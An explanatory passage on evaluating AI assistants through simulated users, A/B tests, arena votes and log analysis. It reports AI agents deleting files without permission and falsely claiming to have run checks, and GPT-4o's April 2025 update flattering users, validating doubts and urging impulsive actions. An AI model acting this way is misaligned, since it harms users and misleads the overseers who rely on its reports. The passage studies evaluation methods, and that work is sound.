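SimulatorArena tested ranking, and its simulators did fairly well. The two τ-bench studies each compared success rates for people and simulators using a single agent, so they show little about whether simulators can rank agents. Seshadri and colleagues also found that the simulation suited some groups of people better than others. Wang and Hu's differences were between subjects rather than groups of people, but in both cases the simulator has to reproduce a small difference, which a large error in the overall level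 can easily obscure.

Predicting what one particular person will do is harder still. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared 40 people who shopped with Amazon's assistant, Rufus, with a model simulating each of them. The simulations matched people's decisions about whether to buy with an F1 score of 0.9 (1 is perfect), but a model that always bought something would get the same score if people bought in 82% of sessions. The person and their simulation chose the same product in only about 2% of pairs.

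Tests with simulated users may also rank assistants incorrectly. Suppose one assistant is better than another only because it asks about missing details. If simulated users give every detail in their first message, the two assistants will tie. Tests with the simulated patients in the Oxford trial, who did much better than real participants, might have missed such an advantage.

### Models trained to imitate users

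Naous and colleagues argue that training a model to be helpful makes it bad at imitating users, because it learns to write clear and complete messages. They trained UserLM-8b on the human side of about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o summarised what each person wanted without giving the details. UserLM-8b learned to predict the person's next message, or a marker that ends the conversation, from that summary and the conversation so far.

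UserLM-8b predicted real users' messages in a separate collection much better than the models it was compared with. Its perplexity was 7.4, compared with 20.8 for the best of the others. A perplexity of 7.4 is about the uncertainty of choosing between 7.4 equally likely words or word fragments each time. When UserLM-8b replaced GPT-4o as the user in coding and maths conversations, the assistant's success rate fell from 74.6% to 57.4%.

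Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. It could be, but an assistant will also fail more often if the simulated user explains the task badly. Distinguishing between these two explanations would require results from people on the same tasks.

Zhou and colleagues made that kind of comparison for customer service. They combined measures of behaviour, agent success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100, on which people scored 92.7 when compared with other people. The best general-purpose model scored 76.0. UserLM-8b, which sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent, scored 62.0, and three other models trained for user simulation or human-like behaviour scored between 46.9 and 67.2. The agent succeeded less often with these four models than with people. The researchers attribute this to poor role-playing rather than realism. But UserLM-8b is small and learned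 from chats with ChatGPT, so a larger model trained on real customer service conversations might do much better.

Telling an ordinary model to act more like a person is cheaper but unreliable. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and express uncertainty. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty in 13% of messages, about twice as often as people. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues gave simulated users a typical name and a home city. This reduced the simulation's error for Indian participants by 7.9 points but increased it for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points.

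### Validating a simulator for a particular use

A developer who wants to rank assistants should test several, including some close in quality, with both people and the simulator. Zhou and colleagues recommend giving people a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and a range of difficulty, then reporting whether the simulator's ranking holds. The people in this check should not be the ones whose conversations shaped the simulator.

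Close rankings are expensive to check. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 70%, a developer needs this many conversations with each assistant:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ 0.1² = 353

Testing both assistants would cost about $3,800 at SimulatorArena's cost of $5.33 per tutoring conversation. By then, the developer would already know from the human results which assistant was better. The check is worth the cost only if the developer then uses the simulator to rank many other assistants.

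To estimate an agent's success rate, the developer can correct the simulator's results in the same way as a model judge's, using results from people on a random sample of the tasks. The developer needs new human results for each important version of the agent, because the simulator's error may change.

To measure differences between groups directly, a developer needs a sample with enough people from each group. Testing a simulator against American customers in their twenties doesn't show that it works for anyone else. These checks also apply only to the model and instructions tested, since replacing the simulating model can change the result by nine points.

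Simulated users need much less validation when they are used only to find faults. If an agent refunds the wrong order when a simulated customer changes their mind, the developer can read the transcript and fix the fault, even if no person would have phrased the request that way. The developer needs human data to estimate how often the fault will affect customers, or to claim that the agent has no other faults.

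## What records of deployed systems show

Developers of popular chatbots could argue that they don't need to recruit people for studies because their customers already test the product every day. When OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* came out in April 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, asking their own questions for their own reasons. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult would have needed about 139,000 people to detect a small change in treatment failures, and OpenAI could reach that many with 0.03% of its weekly users.

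OpenAI would not learn whose treatment had failed, however. A company mostly records what people do inside its own product.

| Record | People observed | What the company records | What it usually doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Users who choose to click | Approval or disapproval of an answer | What everyone else thought |
| A/B test | Users randomly given one of two versions | Differences in clicks, preferences and amount of use | How people would have done without the product |
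| Voting arena | Visitors to a public website | Which of two anonymous answers a visitor prefers | Whether the visitor did anything with the answer |
| Conversation logs read by a model | Users whose conversations are in the sample | Messages, actions and the model's labels for them | What users left out, and what they did afterwards |

### Clicks and A/B tests

Suppose 900 of 1,000 users are satisfied with a chatbot's answers. One in 100 satisfied users clicks thumbs-up, and five in 100 dissatisfied users click thumbs-down. The company receives nine thumbs-up and five thumbs-down, an approval rate of 64%. It then makes the chatbot more flattering, and two in 100 satisfied users now click thumbs-up because they enjoy the compliments. Approval rises to 78% (18 of 23 clicks), although the same 900 users are satisfied.

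People also click feedback buttons before they know how the advice turned out. Someone with a sudden violent headache may thank the chatbot for suggesting a dark room and learn the next day that the headache came from a haemorrhage.

In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some of its users a new version and compares them with users of the old one. This is a randomised trial in which people pursue their own goals, so it avoids the main weakness of the Oxford trial's written cases. The usual weakness of an A/B test is the choice of outcome. In the example above, the test would show that the new version caused the rise in approval, but the company could still wrongly conclude that more people were satisfied. The amount of use is also ambiguous, since people may send more messages because the chatbot is helpful or because its first answer was useless. Users may not know that they are in a test,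 which raises the same problem of consent as Facebook's experiment.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. In April 2025 it prepared an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that changed the use of feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

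That explanation is OpenAI's early assessment. In its first account, three days earlier, OpenAI simply blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Neither account describes an experiment that separates the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes. But the explanation is plausible, because training can turn raters' mild preference for agreement into a strong tendency for the model to agree.

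Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared datasets without live users. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and they did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update with good results, and it chose to release it.

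The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. Besides flattering people, the model was validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

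The offline evaluations missed the fault because none of those used to approve releases tracked sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk. The A/B test missed it because it relied on measures such as approval, and people tend to approve of flattery, as they did in the trials of flattering chatbots. Testing more users would have made the estimate of approval more precise without giving OpenAI a better warning. OpenAI had also used the same kind of click in training and in testing, so a favourable result partly showed that training had increased those clicks.

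The testers came closest to finding the problem. But OpenAI doesn't report how often testers have misgivings about updates that turn out to be harmless, so this case doesn't show that it should always have deferred to them. A more practical response to vague unease is to ask the testers for examples and then build a test that counts how often the behaviour occurs.

The episode also offers some support for relying on deployment. Feedback helped OpenAI recognise the fault within about two days of the full release, faster than anyone could have recruited participants for a trial. OpenAI thanked people who had "spoken up". Written complaints can also describe a problem, which clicks can't do. But the company had already given the update to all of ChatGPT's users before it recognised the fault.

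OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In training, it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is a better signal than an immediate click, though someone can stay satisfied for years with a chatbot that endorsed a bad decision. OpenAI did not publish the A/B test's size, length or figures, so outsiders can't tell how favourable the results were.

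### How arena votes become rankings

Public voting arenas release much more of their data. The best known, Arena, began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now run by a company of the same name. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better answer or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count towards the ranking only if the visitor cast them before seeing the names.

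Some visitors have a real task, and others type a riddle to see which model gets it wrong. Either way, the vote is a rater's judgement and doesn't record whether the visitor went on to use the answer.

Counting each model's wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every AI model a score and chooses the scores that best fit all the votes. It relies on the same S-shaped function as the reward models in RLHF. On the scale familiar from chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, the formula is:

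chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B − A) ÷ 400))

If A has 1,300 points and B has 1,200, A's chance of winning is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−0.25)) = 0.64, or 64%

The method can rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as a chain of other comparisons connects them. It assumes that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A will tend to beat C. It also counts a loss the same whether the model wrote a dull poem or told someone with a haemorrhage to lie down.

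### Private tests and published scores

Arena lets companies test unreleased models under code names. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that this distorted the ranking because a company could test many versions and publish only the best score. They drew on data from two million contests and 243 models. They found that in early 2025 Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested ten. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

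Choosing the best of several scores helps a company partly through luck, because every score contains some random error and the highest probably has an error in its favour. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. Arena is right, since identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time at this level of precision, but a company that publishes only the higher score still benefits from that noise.

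The size of the benefit is less certain. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, so their simulation isn't a reliable guide. Arena objected that the result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

A rough calculation gives something in between. The scores of the identical copies had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. The best of 27 equally good versions would, on average, score about two standard errors too high:

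2 × 11 = 22 points

This would raise a model's chance of beating an equal opponent from 50% to 53%. That could move it past several close rivals, but not from the middle of the table to the top. Arena pointed out that the error shrinks as new votes arrive.

If voters really prefer one version of a model to another, collecting new votes won't remove the difference. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. Some of that gap may be luck too, but a company with many versions can find one that voters do prefer. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps companies identify their best models, but that is true only if the version that wins the most votes is also the most useful.

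Llama 4 gives good reason to doubt Arena's ranking, because Meta entered a version customised to appeal to voters. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer and that Arena was adding the publicly available version. Willison later responded to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, objecting that private testing encourages companies to game the ranking and hides useful information about the versions that did badly.

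Companies also receive conversations from the arena, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data. In an experiment, the researchers raised the share of arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, and its win rate on the ArenaHard benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a model judge. The experiment therefore shows that arena data helps with similar prompts, but it doesn't show how many more human votes the model would win.

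Another dispute is mostly about definitions. Arena accused the researchers of undercounting open models, whose share it put at 40.9%. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models that anyone can download but whose developers release less information. These add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Arena changed some of its rules afterwards. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 it has marked the score of a model it tested before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. This helps correct scores that were high by luck. But the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still let companies test several versions and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues' first recommendation was to publish every score, including those of versions a company abandons. Arena also earns money by selling evaluations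 to AI companies, including some that it ranks.

### Adjusting for style

Voters may reward a model for long, neatly formatted answers. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research group then running the arena tried to separate this effect from the quality of the content. It added four features to the Bradley–Terry calculation: length, headings, bold text and lists. For length, the feature is based on:

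(length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B)

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens (words or parts of words) differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. The calculation then estimates how much each feature helps a model win, and each model's score reflects what remains after those effects are removed. Length had about eight times the weight of any formatting feature.

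The ranking changed considerably. GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth to 11th and Grok-2-mini from sixth to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to tenth. In 2025 Arena also began adjusting for emojis and emotional tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Meta's customised Llama 4 model dropped after the adjustment.

These corrections may also remove credit that a longer answer deserves for its useful content. LMSYS acknowledged this and hoped to run randomised experiments.

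Arena continues to find new biases. In March 2026 it began turning a tenth of its ordinary chats into comparisons between two models. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now adjusts for both, but it can correct only for biases that someone has thought of and measured.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive outputs are to typical users, not performance on long and consequential tasks. The point about long tasks is fair, because visitors vote soon after reading an answer. But the claim about persuasiveness is too strong, because votes also reflect some of an answer's substance. Visitors can notice when a program doesn't run or an answer ignores their question.

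### Using models to read the logs

Logs contain more information than votes, and a language model can label far more conversations than people could read. Arena has published several examples in 2026. In June it launched a ranking of AI agents based on how people used them for work such as programming and financial analysis. Arena says it analysed millions of interactions. It tracks signs of success or trouble, such as whether people download the resulting file, express disapproval or have to try again, instead of asking for votes. Arena also randomly varies which models and other components an agent uses, so the ranking works like a large, published A/B test.

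Deciding what to count is difficult. Arena's steerability measure was originally the share of mistakes an agent fixed after the user pointed them out. Suppose agent X makes 20 mistakes and fixes 18, while agent Y makes four and fixes three. X would score 90% and Y 75%, although Y made far fewer mistakes. In September 2026, Arena changed the measure so that agents also get credit for being right the first time.

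In October, Arena began using a model judge instead of rules to detect failed computer commands. The rules had treated some successful tests and empty searches as failures and had missed some real errors. The judge will make mistakes too, and Arena can estimate how often from human labels on a random sample.

Logs are particularly useful for finding faults that nobody thought to test for. The Alignment Index, which Arena introduced in October 2026, compares 27 models across 90,000 real sessions for unauthorised actions, false attribution and false claims to have completed something. Agents had deleted files without permission and claimed to have run checks that they never ran. A user who didn't notice such a false claim might give the session a thumbs-up, so the rating would not reveal the fault. The sample is still small for rare faults. It averages about 3,300 sessions per model, so a fault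 that occurs once in 10,000 sessions would probably not appear for a given model.

Arena has also begun ranking models without new votes. Its *Product Changelog* describes AutoEvals, introduced in July 2026, which uses reward models trained on millions of earlier preferences. These reward models may have learned any bias voters had toward long or flattering answers.

Medical conversations are harder to assess from logs. Bean and colleagues wrote the cases, so they knew which symptoms participants had left out. If a user in a real log doesn't say that a headache came on suddenly, the log doesn't show whether it came on gradually or the user forgot to mention it. A model reading the log can detect that the chatbot never asked about the onset, but it can't determine whether the advice was right for that person.

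### Following users after the conversation

None of these records include people who never tried the chatbot, so they can't show how well those people would manage as new users. People who gave up on it after a bad experience no longer click or vote. Arena's visitors choose to spend time comparing AI models, so they may be better at writing prompts than most patients. Collecting millions more conversations from the same sort of people would not fill these gaps.

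Companies could learn much more from their existing users. In an A/B test of health advice, a company could ask a random sample of users for permission to contact them a week later. It would then ask whether they had followed the advice, whether they had seen a doctor and what the doctor had found. Users who became seriously ill might be the least likely to reply, so the company would also need to compare response rates between the two versions. To compare the chatbot with no chatbot, it could also follow customers still waiting for access, as one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested.

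Such a test would be a user study with the scale and real goals that studies of recruited participants usually lack. But it would depend on the company being willing to publish an unfavourable result. Independent researchers could reduce that problem by agreeing in advance on which outcomes to measure and receiving the anonymised data directly.
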